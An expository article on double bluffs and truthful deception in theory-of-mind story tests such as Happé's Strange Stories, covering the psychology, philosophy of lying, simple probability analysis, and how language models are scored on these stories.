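# Double bluffs and truthful deception in theory-of-mind story tests of language models

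## Theory-of-mind stories and why language models are given them

In a double bluff, a speaker tries to deceive a distrustful hearer by telling the truth, expecting the hearer to take it for a lie. Since 1994 psychologists have put double bluffs into short written stories, along with white lies, jokes, sarcasm and other puzzling remarks, and have asked children and adults why the character spoke that way. Since 2023 researchers have also given these stories to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

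The stories test theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, and to use this to explain or predict what they do. The concept goes back to a 1978 study in which David Premack and Guy Woodruff examined whether chimpanzees could anticipate their caretakers' behaviour (van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues, *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, 2023).

### False beliefs, first and second order

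The classic tests of theory of mind use a character with a false belief. If the character's belief is true, a child can predict what the character will do just by looking at where things are, without thinking about the character's mind. A character with a false belief acts on where they think things are, which differs from where things actually are.

*Theory of Mind Deficit versus Faulty Procedural Memory in Autism Spectrum Disorders* (Romero-Munguía, 2013) retells a much-used story. It begins with John and Mary meeting an ice-cream man in the park. John has no money, but the man promises to stay in the park all afternoon, so John goes home to get some. The man then decides to sell at the school instead, and Mary learns of this. John still believes, wrongly, that the man is in the park. This is a first-order belief, which is a belief about the world.

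The ice-cream man then passes John's house and tells him about the change of plan, but Mary does not know that the two have met. When she calls at the house, John's mother says that he has gone to buy an ice cream. Mary thinks he has gone to the park, because she thinks he still believes the man is there. This is a second-order belief, a belief about what someone else believes. Stories can add further layers, and De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, define the order of a task as the number of mental states that a reader has to nest inside one another.

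In the Sally-Anne task, the best-known first-order test, Sally puts a ball in one place and leaves, Anne moves it, and the child must say where Sally will look when she comes back. The experimenter also asks where the ball really is, a control question described in *What Do You Have in Mind?* (Eddy, 2019). The answer helps show whether a child who gets the main question wrong has lost track of the ball or has misjudged where Sally thinks it is.

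In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith gave this task to children with autism. About 80 per cent failed, while most typically developing four-year-olds passed. The result suggested that the social difficulties of autism come from an inability to represent other people's mental states. But about one in five of the autistic children had passed, and in later studies autistic people with normal verbal IQ did as well as control groups, even on second-order tasks. Many who passed still had serious trouble in everyday social life.

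The psychologist Happé (1994) offered two possible explanations for this in *An Advanced Test of Theory of Mind*. The people who passed may have had a theory of mind that developed very late or that some further impairment kept them from using well. Or they may have solved the tasks by a method that involved no theory of mind and worked only because the tasks, unlike ordinary conversation, state who saw what and who knows what. The tasks were also too easy for adults to show which explanation was right. According to *Another advanced test of theory of mind*, a study of very able adults with autism or Asperger syndrome, second-order tests reach their ceiling at a mental age of about six.

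### The Strange Stories

Happé's remedy was a set of stories closer to real conversation. In each, which is a few lines long, someone says something puzzling and the reader has to explain it. In her example, someone asks what you think of a new dress that you find hideous. You might say that it is nice in order to spare the owner's feelings, to be sarcastic, to be funny, or to trick the owner into going out in it and looking awful. The words are the same each time, and only the circumstances show the motive. Happé wrote the stories so that ordinary readers would find just one interpretation, and she left out the questions that guide people through a false-belief task.

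The full test has 24 of these stories, two each of twelve types: lie, white lie, joke, pretence, misunderstanding, persuasion, appearance and reality, figure of speech, sarcasm, forgetting, double bluff, and contrary emotions. After each story, the reader answers a truth question, "Was it true, what X said?", and then a why-question, "Why did X say that?" The why-question tests theory of mind, while the truth question only checks that the reader has followed the story.

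Happé's paper prints eight sample stories. In one, a girl holds a banana to her ear and calls it a telephone. In another, a boy calls a huge dog an elephant, and in a third, a girl blames the dog for a vase she broke herself. The remark is literally false in seven of the stories, and the reader must explain why someone would say it. The double bluff is the exception, because its speaker, a captured soldier, tells the truth. A reader could get through the other seven using the rule that false remarks need a hidden motive and true ones do not, but that rule fails on the double bluff.

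The stories revealed difficulties that the older tests had missed. Every autistic participant who had done consistently well on second-order tasks gave at least one wrong account of a character's state of mind, while none of the ten adult controls did. One participant thought that a mother's sarcastic "That's what I call politeness!" was meant "not to shock her daughter". Happé concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because the control adults were students and probably had higher IQs. Other researchers have since translated the test, adapted it for other cultures and filmed it.

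### Control stories and the shorter set

A reader may fail to explain a white lie because they have trouble following the text, or connecting a fact in the first sentence to one in the last, rather than because they don't understand minds. Happé therefore added six control stories about physical events. In one, Sally sows vegetable seeds, birds eat them all, and the reader is asked why she will have no vegetables. The answer doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. If a reader can answer questions like this but can't explain the white lie, poor reading is a less likely cause.

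How much less likely depends on how hard the control stories are, and Happé's were very easy. No participant in any group scored below five out of six. Everyone could follow a simple story, but some participants may still have been unable to follow one as demanding as the stories about minds.

White, Hill and colleagues (2009), in *Revisiting the Strange Stories*, tried to close this gap. They started with a shorter version of the test that Fletcher and colleagues had used in a 1995 brain-imaging study, with the eight most demanding mental-state stories, eight physical stories that healthy young adults found about equally hard, and eight passages of unconnected sentences. One of the harder physical stories is also about a war. The Blue army is stronger on the ground and the Yellow army in the air, heavy fog covers the mountains on the day of the last battle, and Blue wins. The reader has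 to work out that planes are of little use in fog, which requires inference but no reasoning about anyone's beliefs.

Some of these physical stories were too hard for children because they required worldly knowledge, such as why a rich man might take a loan at 5 per cent while his savings earn 8. White and colleagues replaced four of them and wrote two further sets, one about animals and one about natural events, all matched in difficulty to the mental-state stories. Each type of text removes one more element. The human stories include people but ask nothing about their thoughts, the animal stories have no people, and the nature stories have no living agents, though the reader still has to connect information across the text. The unconnected sentences remove that requirement too. Children with autism fell behind on the mental-state, human and animal stories but kept up on the nature stories,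 which is good evidence that their difficulty was not with reading.

Researchers have tested language models on items from this set, so its exact contents matter. White and colleagues name four types of mental-state story (double bluff, white lie, persuasion and misunderstanding) but do not label the individual stories. The texts of the stories support the following sorting.

| Story | What happens | Type | Is the remark true? |
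|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle | Simon, a known liar, tells his brother that the stolen ping-pong paddle is under his bed; the brother looks in the cupboard | Double bluff, but only loosely | No |
| Prisoner | A captured soldier tells the enemy where his army's tanks are | Double bluff | Yes |
| Sausages | Greedy Brian asks for extra sausages, saying that he will get no dinner at home | Persuasion | No |
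| Kittens | Mrs Smith, who would never harm her kittens, says that she will have to drown them if nobody buys them | Persuasion | No |
| Hat | Peter tells his aunt that her ugly new hat is very nice | White lie | No |
| Rabbit | Helen, who wanted a rabbit, tells her parents that a set of encyclopedias is just what she wanted | White lie | No |
| Mrs Peabody | A nervous woman offers her purse to a man who only wants to ask the time | Misunderstanding | She makes no claim |
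| Burglar | A burglar confesses to a policeman who only wants to tell him that he has dropped a glove | Misunderstanding | Yes, but he is not trying to deceive |

The paddle story is a doubtful example of a double bluff. The scoring guide gives full marks for answering that Jim, the brother, knows Simon lies, and it treats the paddle as really being in the cupboard. On that reading, Simon tells an ordinary lie and Jim sees through it. The reader has to understand that Jim distrusts Simon, but does not have to imagine a speaker who expects to be distrusted and takes advantage of it. That leaves the prisoner story as the only strict double bluff of the eight. Each story is worth two points, so someone who gets the prisoner story completely wrong can still score 14 out of 16. Van Duijn and colleagues tested models and children on a different set of seven stories, which also includes just one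 double bluff.

### From story to prompt

A language model is a very large neural network that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It produces an answer by repeating that prediction, each time taking into account the question and what it has written so far, as *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) explains. A model with only this training is called a base model. It continues whatever text it is given, so it may not follow a question with an answer.

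Most models that the public uses have had more training. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models, developers usually first train the model on instructions paired with suitable responses, which makes it instruction-tuned, and then often on pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. Reasoning models, such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, go through a further round of reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to train them to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Users of earlier models could get something similar by adding a request to think step by step. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) says that reasoning models have this kind of prompting built into their weights.

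The Strange Stories are already text, so they are easy to turn into prompts. Van Duijn and colleagues combined an instruction, the story and a question. The instruction, which was close to the one they gave children, was to answer accurately, "without using many words". For base models, they recast the questions as sentences to complete, such as "Sally will look for the ball in the". They put each question in a fresh prompt so that one answer could not influence the next. De Haan and colleagues instead gave the story and the truth question first, then asked the why-question in the same conversation, so a model had already answered whether the remark was true before it had to explain it. Bujka, Lukács and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?*, dropped the truth question and asked one open why-question about each story in the set of White and colleagues. They also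 kept control stories and added six about invented animals with invented habits, where general knowledge could not supply the answer.

Theory-of-mind stories appeal to researchers because a person and a model can read the same words, answer the same question and be marked on the same scale. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) lists false-belief tasks and the Strange Stories as the two foundational ways of probing theory of mind in models. *CogToM* (2026), a broad benchmark, includes several of Happé's story types. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) uses the stories for a version of the Turing test in which human and machine judges see two answers to the same story, one from a person and one from GPT-4 or GPT-5, and have to tell which is which.

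Some researchers doubt that the stories measure what they are meant to. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, point out that models have failed on simple modifications of such tests, and that a person and a model may reach the same answer by different processes. They prefer economic games, in which the model is a participant and has to outguess an opponent. Happé had a similar doubt in 1994, that her participants might pass by a method unrelated to understanding minds.

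It is fairly clear how a model could answer the double-bluff questions without theory of mind. The question of whether the prisoner told the truth doesn't require any, because the story states where the tanks are. To answer why he told the truth, a model has to say that he expected his captors to disbelieve him. It could work this out from what each side believes, or it could repeat an explanation from its training text, which probably included the original story because it has been in print for decades. Either way the answer would be the same, so one correct reply cannot show whether the model understands that a true statement can be meant to deceive.

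## What a double bluff is

### The prisoner story

In Happé's prisoner story, the Red army has captured a soldier from the Blue army during a war between them and wants to know where his army's tanks are. His captors know that the tanks are either by the sea or in the mountains. They also know that he will want to save his army, so they are certain he will lie. The prisoner is brave and clever and will not let them find the tanks, which are really in the mountains. When they ask where the tanks are, he says they are in the mountains.

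Hao and Liu (2016), in *A Mind-Reader Does Not Always Have Deontological Moral Judgments and Prosocial Behavior*, read this story to people in Beijing aged between 8 and 70 and asked them Happé's question, which is why the prisoner said what he said. The explanation runs through a chain of beliefs:

1. The prisoner believes, correctly, that the tanks are in the mountains.
2. The captors believe that the tanks are in one of two places, but don't know which.
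3. The captors believe that the prisoner will lie.
4. The prisoner believes that the captors expect a lie.
5. He therefore expects them to take "in the mountains" for a lie and to conclude that the tanks are by the sea.
6. He wants them to conclude this, because they will then search the wrong place.

The reader learns that the captors expect a lie, but has to infer that the prisoner knows this. The only clues are that he is clever and that his answer would otherwise be absurd. A reader who misses the inference sees a man who is determined to protect the tanks tell the enemy where they are, and may decide that he spoke out of fear, an answer that earns no marks.

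The missing belief is also complicated. Jolliffe and Baron-Cohen (1999), in *The Strange Stories Test*, argue that double-bluff stories require third-order theory of mind. A reader can follow an ordinary lie by grasping that the speaker knows he will lie, but to follow the prisoner, the reader has to grasp that he knows that his captors think he will lie. The autistic participants and those with Asperger syndrome had all passed second-order tests, yet more of them misjudged a character's state of mind on the double bluffs than on any of the other eight types of story. The extra layer may explain this, although Jolliffe and Baron-Cohen also suggest that these participants may have been unfamiliar with double bluffs.

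A statement is a double bluff if the speaker believes it, expects the hearer not to believe it, and says it so that the hearer, by disbelieving it, will come to believe something false.

In a double bluff, the speaker expects to be disbelieved. This separates it from a misleading truth told to a trusting hearer, where the speaker says something true that will lead the hearer to a false conclusion. The prisoner's remark isn't misleading in that way, because anyone who believed it would know where the tanks were.

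A double bluff requires an intention to deceive, because a speaker can expect disbelief without wanting it. In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, when a wolf finally comes, the boy may well expect the villagers to ignore him, but he shouts in the hope that they won't. He is telling the truth to people who distrust him, but he isn't trying to deceive them, so he isn't double bluffing.

### When the truth is the safer answer

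Suppose the captors have time to search only one place. They search the place the prisoner names if they believe him, and the other place if they don't. Let p be the probability that they believe him.

If he tells the truth, they find the tanks when they believe him, which happens with probability p. If he lies and says the tanks are by the sea, they find the tanks when they disbelieve him, which happens with probability 1 − p. The truth is therefore safer when p is below one half.

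If p is 0.2, the truth gives the tanks away 20 per cent of the time and a lie gives them away 80 per cent of the time, so he should tell the truth. If p is 0.9, the truth gives them away 90 per cent of the time and a lie 10 per cent, so he should tell an ordinary lie. Happé's captors are certain that he will lie, so p is zero. The truth is then safe, and a lie is certain to give the tanks away.

If the captors are exactly as likely to believe the prisoner as to disbelieve him, they will find the tanks half the time whichever answer he gives. They would do equally well by ignoring him and tossing a coin.

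This assumes that the captors are equally ready to believe either answer, but they may think the coast is an unlikely place for tanks. Suppose they would search the mountains 60 per cent of the time if he named the mountains, and 80 per cent of the time if he named the sea. He should still tell the truth, even though they will probably believe it, because a lie would be worse. In general, he should give whichever answer makes them less likely to search the mountains.

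The number of hiding places also matters. The story has only two, so captors who disbelieve "in the mountains" will settle on the sea. If there were a third place, such as a forest, they would pick either the sea or the forest, and the tanks would be safe in both cases. If he lied and they disbelieved him, they would choose between the two places he didn't name, one of which is right. Assuming they choose at random, a lie loses the tanks with probability (1 − p)/2, where p is the chance that they believe him. The truth loses them with probability p, so it is better only when p is below one third. With n places the threshold is 1/n, so a double bluff needs more distrust as the number of hiding places grows.

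A double bluff is a gamble when the speaker is unsure how much the hearer distrusts him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives an example from the philosopher Newey in which a woman, Sarah, decides against the gamble. She wants Andrew to believe, falsely, that the food company Kraft is about to bid for its rival Cadbury, so that he will buy Cadbury shares. Andrew distrusts her. She could tell him truthfully that there is no bid and hope that he believes the opposite, but he might not. Instead, she has Charlie, whom Andrew trusts, tell him that the bid is coming and that Sarah believes it isn't. Then she tells Andrew that it is coming. Andrew thinks she is saying something she believes is false, and concludes that she is mistaken and the bid is real. This plan requires an accomplice and a lie, but Sarah doesn't have to guess how much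 Andrew distrusts her.

Sutter (2009), in *Deception Through Telling the Truth?!*, used a sender-receiver game, in which one player knows something the other doesn't and sends a message that costs nothing and need not be true. Some senders told the truth because they expected the receiver not to follow the message. Sutter found a lot of this behaviour and argues that it should count as deception, which researchers would miss if they counted only false messages.

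The prisoner calculated with a fixed p, but the captors can reason about what he expects. If they work out that he expects them to distrust him, they will believe "in the mountains" and find the tanks. If he foresees this, he should lie and say that the tanks are by the sea. But if they foresee that lie, they will search the mountains, and he would have done better to tell the truth. Each further layer of "they know that I know" reverses the best answer, and there is no natural place to stop.

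Game theorists handle contests like this by having each side act unpredictably. The captors can guarantee themselves an even chance of finding the tanks only by ignoring the prisoner's answer and tossing a coin. If they tend to believe or disbelieve him and he can tell which, he can lower their chances. For instance, if they search where he says with probability p = 0.4, he can hold their chances to 40 per cent by telling the truth.

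An old joke, reputedly a favourite of Freud's, illustrates this regress. Two men, Trofim and Pavel, are on a train from Moscow. Trofim asks where Pavel is going, and Pavel says Pinsk. Trofim calls him a liar and accuses him of saying Pinsk to make Trofim think he is going to Minsk, when he really is going to Pinsk. Pavel has tried a double bluff and Trofim has seen through it. A more devious Pavel, who was really going to Minsk, could say Pinsk and let Trofim think he had detected a double bluff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a triple bluff. Pavel gives the same answer as before, but now it is false and he wants Trofim to believe it.

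Happé's story avoids the regress by describing captors who are certain the prisoner will lie and show no sign of suspecting anything cleverer. The question of why he answered as he did therefore has one good answer. With more experienced interrogators, the same reply might have been a mistake.

### Deceiving without lying

Did the prisoner lie? *Lying and Deception* gives the standard philosophical definition of a lie as a remark that the speaker thinks is false and makes in order to deceive. Under the slightly more exact definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls traditional, a liar makes a statement to another person, believes it is false, and intends that person to believe it is true.

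Like a liar, the prisoner makes a statement to other people, but he believes what he says and wants his captors not to believe it. He intends to deceive them about the tanks by getting them to disbelieve him.

The traditional definition of lying depends on what the speaker believes, not on the facts. Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", set in the Spanish Civil War, illustrates this. Fascist guards interrogate a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, about where his comrade Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks that Gris is with his cousins, so he tells the guards that Gris is in the cemetery. By chance, Gris is there, and the guards arrest him.

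On the traditional definition, Ibbieta lied, although his statement was true and deceived nobody about where Gris was. Happé's prisoner also says something true about a hiding place, but he believes it and hopes it will deceive. The answer to the truth question in the Strange Stories would be yes for both men, so the question can't show which one lied.

In 1977 the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan proposed a narrower definition of lying, based on a distinction between stating and asserting. To state something, a speaker must use words and intend the hearer to recognise that he is using them in a standard sense. To assert it, he must also believe that the circumstances justify the hearer in thinking that the speaker accepts what he is saying and means to help convince the hearer that he accepts it. They define a lie as an assertion that the speaker believes to be false or not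 true. In their view, lying differs from other deception because the liar gets his victim to trust him and then betrays that trust.

By this standard the prisoner doesn't even assert that the tanks are in the mountains, because he is relying on his captors to have no reason to trust him. For the same reason, saying that they were by the sea wouldn't have been a lie. Chisholm and Feehan accept this consequence in a similar case from Kant. A thief seizes a man by the throat and demands to know where his money is, and the man says that he has none. They hold that the man isn't lying, because he doesn't think the thief has any grounds for believing him.

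The philosopher Thomas Carson finds this unacceptable, since it means that a notorious liar cannot lie to people who he knows distrust him. Carson's own definition requires the speaker to guarantee that the statement is true. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this definition seems to have the same problem, because it is hard to see how anyone can give a guarantee that he knows the hearer won't accept. Alan Strudler instead replies that the thief may find his victim credible without finding him trustworthy, since a man who fears violence has a reason to tell the truth. A captured soldier might be credible for the same reason, in which case "by the sea", the answer the prisoner didn't give, could have been a lie. The dispute doesn't affect the answer he did give, because he believed it.

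The same conclusion follows more simply from the logic of lying in van Ditmarsch's *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011), which classifies announcements only by what the speaker believes. An announcement is truthful if the speaker believes it, lying if the speaker believes the opposite, and bluffing if the speaker is unsure. Van Ditmarsch deliberately leaves out the speaker's intentions. The prisoner believes what he says, so under these definitions his double bluff is a truthful announcement and not a bluff.

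Leaving out intention makes the logic simpler, but it also means that the prisoner and a soldier who had decided to betray his army would be making the same kind of announcement. Van Ditmarsch models three simple hearers. One believes everything he is told, even if this makes his beliefs inconsistent, one believes only what fits with his existing beliefs, and one revises his earlier beliefs to fit the new one. The captors have no firm belief about where the tanks are, so "in the mountains" contradicts nothing they believe about the location, and all three hearers would accept it and go to the mountains. A double bluff needs a hearer who treats the announcement as evidence for its opposite, and the logic would have to include the hearer's opinion of the speaker to represent this. Van Ditmarsch mentions a manuscript in which other logicians begin to do so by labelling agents as truthful, lying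 or bluffing.

Several philosophers, including Carson, Roy Sorensen and Don Fallis, have argued that lying doesn't require an intention to deceive. Carson's example is a student who denies cheating to a dean who knows he cheated. The student doesn't expect the dean to believe him, but he knows that the dean never punishes anyone who won't confess. The prisoner still wouldn't be a liar on this view, because it requires the speaker to say something he believes to be false, or at least doesn't believe to be true.

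Some writers do count the prisoner as a liar. J. A. Barnes and Donald Davidson treat any statement intended to deceive as a lie, even a truthful one, and Sissela Bok defines lying as "any intentionally deceptive message that is stated". On their view, Trofim was right to call Pavel a liar. This view has some merit, because a true statement that sends the captors to search the beach misleads them as badly as a false one would, and the prisoner intends to mislead them either way.

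On the broad definition, every deceptive statement is a lie, so "he was lying" correctly explains why the prisoner said "in the mountains", but it would explain "by the sea" equally well. The why-question is meant to test whether a reader sees the difference between these answers. David Simpson's account of lying captures that difference better. According to Simpson, a liar pretends to be sincere and wants the hearer to accept the pretence, while someone who pretends to be sincere without wanting this is only pretending to lie. The prisoner is pretending to lie, since his plan works only if his captors think he is lying.

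Jörg Meibauer extends the word "lie" in a more limited way, to true statements by which the speaker implies something he believes to be false. This covers many misleading truths, but it probably doesn't cover the prisoner's. A hearer normally works out what a speaker is implying by assuming that the speaker is trying to be helpful, whereas the captors assume that the prisoner is trying to mislead them. They conclude "by the sea" by rejecting his words, so he hasn't implied it in the way a cooperative speaker would.

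Deceiving is a broader category than lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. This definition doesn't require an untruthful statement, or any statement. If the captors conclude that the tanks are by the sea, the prisoner has deceived them.

Conversely, a speaker whom nobody trusts can say something false so that the hearer will believe the truth. Suppose a boy who constantly plays tricks on his sister wants her to take an umbrella. He might tell her that it will stay dry. He believes this is false, but he isn't lying on the traditional definition, because he doesn't want her to believe it. Together, the boy and the prisoner show that a speaker can mislead with a true remark or inform with a false one.

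### Hard cases

In the paddle story, Jim has looked everywhere except in the cupboard and under his brother Simon's bed, and he asks Simon which of the two places the paddle is in. Jim knows that Simon never tells the truth. Simon says the paddle is under the bed.

Simon's intention is unclear. If he hopes that Jim will believe him, he is telling an ordinary lie that won't work. If he realises that Jim will assume the opposite of whatever he says, his answer is a mistake, because it sends Jim straight to the paddle. He should have said that it was in the cupboard, which would have been a real double bluff. His actual answer could be a double bluff only if the paddle really were under the bed. The story doesn't specify where the paddle is, but Simon is described as never telling the truth, which rules this reading out.

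The same rule would prevent Simon from ever making a double bluff, because he would need both a reputation for lying and a willingness to tell the truth when it suited him. If there are only two options and the hearer knows that the speaker always lies, the hearer learns as much as they would from someone who is always honest.

If Simon realises that Jim distrusts him, it is unclear whether he is lying. Chisholm and Feehan would have to say that he isn't, because he knows that Jim has no reason to believe him. Carson objects to this result, and it looks odd in Simon's case, because most people would say that a boy has lied if he steals a paddle and gives a false answer about where it is.

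Psychologists have nevertheless used "double bluff" for stories like Simon's. In *Investigating the Genetic Basis of Theory of Mind (ToM)*, Xia, Wu and Su (2012) gave 101 adults two such stories, one about a prisoner and one about a fan. They describe both as stories in which a character known by the other to be a big liar deliberately gives the wrong direction. Participants had to say where the other character would look, and why. As in the paddle story, the reader only has to understand that the hearer sees through a lie. Since even a "prisoner" story may have a speaker who lies, a "double bluff" score means little until one has checked what the speaker says and whether he believes it.

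A double bluff can also fail. Suppose the captors take the prisoner at his word, drive to the mountains and capture the tanks. He hasn't deceived them, because they ended up with a true belief. Lying, unlike deceiving, doesn't have to succeed. A child who has homework and tells a friend she has none has lied even if the friend doesn't believe her. "Double bluff" also names what the speaker was trying to do, so a failed one is still a double bluff. Happé's story ends before the captors search anywhere, so strictly speaking it shows an attempt to deceive. The why-question is about the prisoner's reasons, so readers can answer it without knowing the outcome.

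He could fail in two ways. The captors might believe him, or they might see through the bluff, as Trofim sees through Pavel. Either way, they would find the tanks. An onlooker who knew only what he said and where they searched couldn't tell either failure from a genuine confession, because the difference is in what he intended.

Someone can also use the strategy without speaking. Suppose that a woman expects burglars to search her drawers and cupboards, so she leaves her jewellery in a bowl on the kitchen table. She expects them to rule out the table as too obvious. She relies on their assumption that people hide valuables carefully, rather than on distrust of anything she has said. Researchers have given language models a hide-and-seek item based on the same idea.

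She hasn't lied under any definition that requires a statement. Van Ditmarsch argues that a person can lie by failing to act, but only where everyone knows a rule that gives the failure a meaning, as when players in a puzzle must step forward if they know a certain fact. No such rule connects a bowl on a table with a claim about jewellery.

Whether she has deceived the burglars depends on what they think. If they look at the bowl and decide the jewels must be fake because nobody would leave real ones there, she has caused them to form a false belief. If they never think about the bowl, they have no false belief about it. Some philosophers would say she has still deceived them by preventing them from learning the truth, while others would say she has only kept them ignorant.

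## White lies, persuasion and misleading truths

### Sorting the stories

The Strange Stories include double bluffs alongside lies, jokes and sarcastic remarks. Three questions help to tell them apart: whether the statement is true, whether the speaker wants the hearer to believe something false, and whom the remark serves. The table answers these questions for seven of Happé's story types and for the misleading truth, which isn't one of her types.

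| Type | Example | True? | Does the speaker want to give a false belief? | Whom does it serve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | A girl who has broken a vase blames the dog | No | Yes | The speaker |
| White lie | Peter tells his aunt that her ugly new hat is very nice | No | Yes | Mainly the hearer |
| Sarcasm | A mother tells her rude daughter, "That's what I call politeness!" | No | No | The speaker, who wants to rebuke her |
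| Joke | A boy calls a huge dog an elephant | No | No | Both |
| Misunderstanding | A burglar confesses to a policeman who only wants to tell him that he has dropped a glove | Yes | No | The policeman, by accident |
| Persuasion | Greedy Brian asks for extra sausages, saying that he will get no dinner at home | No | Yes | The speaker |
| Double bluff | A captured soldier tells the enemy where his army's tanks really are | Yes | Yes | The speaker and his army |
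| Misleading truth | A businessman who has lost a fortune tells his rivals about it so that they will relax before an auction | Yes | Yes | The speaker |

Of the seven story types, only the double bluff combines a true statement with an attempt to deceive. The burglar also tells the truth, but he is not trying to deceive anyone. He wrongly thinks the policeman is after him, so the false belief in that story is the speaker's.

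In both sarcasm and the double bluff, the speaker wants the hearer to reject the literal words. The mother expects her daughter to reject the compliment and realize that she was rude, while the prisoner expects his captors to reject his true answer and believe something false. The mother also wants her daughter to recognize the sarcasm, but the prisoner's plan fails if his captors see what he is doing.

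Lies and persuasion get the same three answers. In both, the speaker says something false and needs the hearer to believe it. *CogToM* defines a self-serving lie as one that someone tells to avoid a problem or to get their way, which covers both the vase and sausage stories. The stories differ in what the speaker wants. The girl with the vase wants to escape blame, so she only needs her mother to believe her. Brian wants someone to do something for him and tries to get it by arousing pity, as does Mrs Smith when she talks of drowning the kittens.

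The hardest question to answer is often whom a remark benefits. *TactfulToM* (Liu, Pretty and colleagues, 2025), a set of test conversations about white lies, distinguishes two kinds. An altruistic white lie benefits only other people and may leave the speaker worse off, while a Pareto white lie benefits both sides. In one conversation, Pearl suggests an expensive restaurant, and Jamey, who doesn't want to spend the money, says he has to work that weekend. His lie saves him money and keeps Pearl from feeling that she made a bad suggestion.

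Mixed motives can make a test item unfair. *ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) includes a story about a businessman who takes a partner out to dinner. The partner is very interested in a dish that is slightly too salty, and the businessman says that it tastes just right. The correct option is that he is being polite and wants to avoid embarrassment. One of the wrong options is that he wants to please his partner to gain an advantage in later dealings. A reader could defend that answer, since the story specifies that the two men do business together.

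### Trust and distrust

The three questions can't separate a double bluff from a misleading truth, since both are true statements meant to deceive, and both usually serve the speaker. A double bluff depends on the hearer's distrust, whereas a misleading truth, also known as paltering, depends on the hearer believing the statement and inferring something false from it.

Suppose a man has lost a lot of money but has borrowed enough to win an auction. If his rivals trust him, he can tell them about his losses and let them conclude that he is no threat. If they think he never means what he says, he can tell them that he intends to win and let them conclude that he is bluffing. Both statements are true, and both lead to the same false belief. Each plan would fail with the other audience, because distrustful rivals would suspect the story about his losses and prepare for a strong bid, while trusting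 rivals would believe that he intends to win.

The two methods also leave the victim with different beliefs. Rivals who fall for the story about the losses have a true belief about his losses and a false one about his chances. If Happé's captors fall for the double bluff, they have a false belief about what the prisoner told them.

Let p again be the probability that the hearer believes the statement. With two hiding places, the prisoner's double bluff works with probability 1 − p. A misleading truth works only if the hearer believes the statement and draws the wrong conclusion from it. If a hearer who believes it draws that conclusion with probability r, the misleading truth works with probability p × r.

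If r is 0.7, a misleading truth works 63 per cent of the time with a trusting hearer (p = 0.9), while a double bluff works 10 per cent of the time. With a suspicious hearer (p = 0.2), the misleading truth works 14 per cent of the time and the double bluff 80 per cent. A reputation for honesty therefore helps a speaker who misleads with the truth, but makes a double bluff likely to fail.

A reader who can explain the prisoner's answer might still fail to explain a misleading truth, because explaining one requires recognizing that the hearer will conclude something different from what the speaker says.

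### Mr Zhao's losses

One item in *CogToM*, a benchmark from January 2026, comes close to testing a misleading truth. Mr Zhao, a business tycoon, has recently had failures and huge losses, and he is preparing to bid for a valuable piece of land. On the eve of the bidding he invites several competitors to dinner and talks at length about his troubles. He seems so sincere that some of them feel sorry for him and decide that his bid is hopeless. The question is why he said this, and there are four options:

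- He really has had failures and hopes that his competitors will support him.
- He wants to hide his intentions and get his competitors to lower their guard, which will give him an advantage in the bidding.
- He wants to work more closely with his competitors.
- He is showing off his wealth.

The second option is correct. According to the item's explanation, Mr Zhao's complaints make the others think he can't win, so they stop worrying about him.

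The benchmark classifies this item as one of Happé's persuasion stories, in which it says a character influences others through "exaggeration or feigned weakness". That description fits Mrs Smith and Brian, but it fits Mr Zhao less well because the narrator states that he has had huge losses. His weakness is real, and he uses it to create a false impression of his chances. The item therefore tests truthful deception, although this appears in neither its label nor its explanation.

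The first option is a good distractor. Half of it is true, since Mr Zhao has had failures, and it would attract anyone who assumes that a person who tells the truth is being sincere. To reject it, the reader has to accept that Mr Zhao is telling the truth and still look for another motive.

But a reader who skims the first sentence and thinks Mr Zhao invented his losses would also choose the right option, because an ordinary lie would serve the same purpose. The item has no truth question that would expose this mistake. The right option is also easy to guess, since it is the only one that mentions the bidding, which is what the story is about.

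The story also summarises what Mr Zhao says without quoting him, so he may have exaggerated some of it. It doesn't mention whether he can still afford the land. If he can't, his competitors are right to think his bid is hopeless, and he hasn't misled them about that. The item works only if the reader assumes he still has a chance.

Two altered versions of the story would be a better test. In one, Mr Zhao's business would be thriving and he would invent the losses. In the other, the losses would be real, and he would describe them honestly to his bank while asking for more time to repay a loan. A reader who understood the original story would call the invented losses a lie and the talk with the bank sincere, and would see that the dinner in the original was neither.

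### White lies and persuasion in short stories

Chen and colleagues wrote 201 new stories in the style of Happé's because models had probably seen the published ones in training. The stories come with 407 questions, and most have a yes-or-no truth question and a why-question with four options. The researchers wrote the stories in Chinese, had GPT-4 translate them into English and checked the translations by hand. Twenty graduate students answered the Chinese version to provide a human baseline.

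The students got 89.2 per cent of the questions right. The two versions of GPT-4 scored between 76.2 and 84.0 per cent, depending on the version and the language, and the two versions of GPT-3.5 scored between 66.1 and 72.5. The lowest score was 37.8 per cent, from the small model ChatGLM3-6B in English. If about half of the questions have two options and half have four, guessing would score about 37.5 per cent.

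The gap widened when Chen and colleagues gave credit for a story only if every answer about it was right. The students' score fell to 79.6 per cent, and GPT-4's best score fell from 84.0 to 70.1 per cent. This rule matters for white lies because a model may correctly identify a compliment as false but give the wrong reason for the compliment.

The students scored 85 per cent on the white lies alone. The earlier of the two GPT-4 versions scored 77.5 per cent in Chinese and 82.5 in English, and it reached 90 per cent in Chinese when asked to think step by step. There were only 40 white-lie questions, so that last score is a two-answer lead over the students and doesn't show that the model understood white lies better than they did. Chen and colleagues also included persuasion stories and double bluffs but gave no separate score for either.

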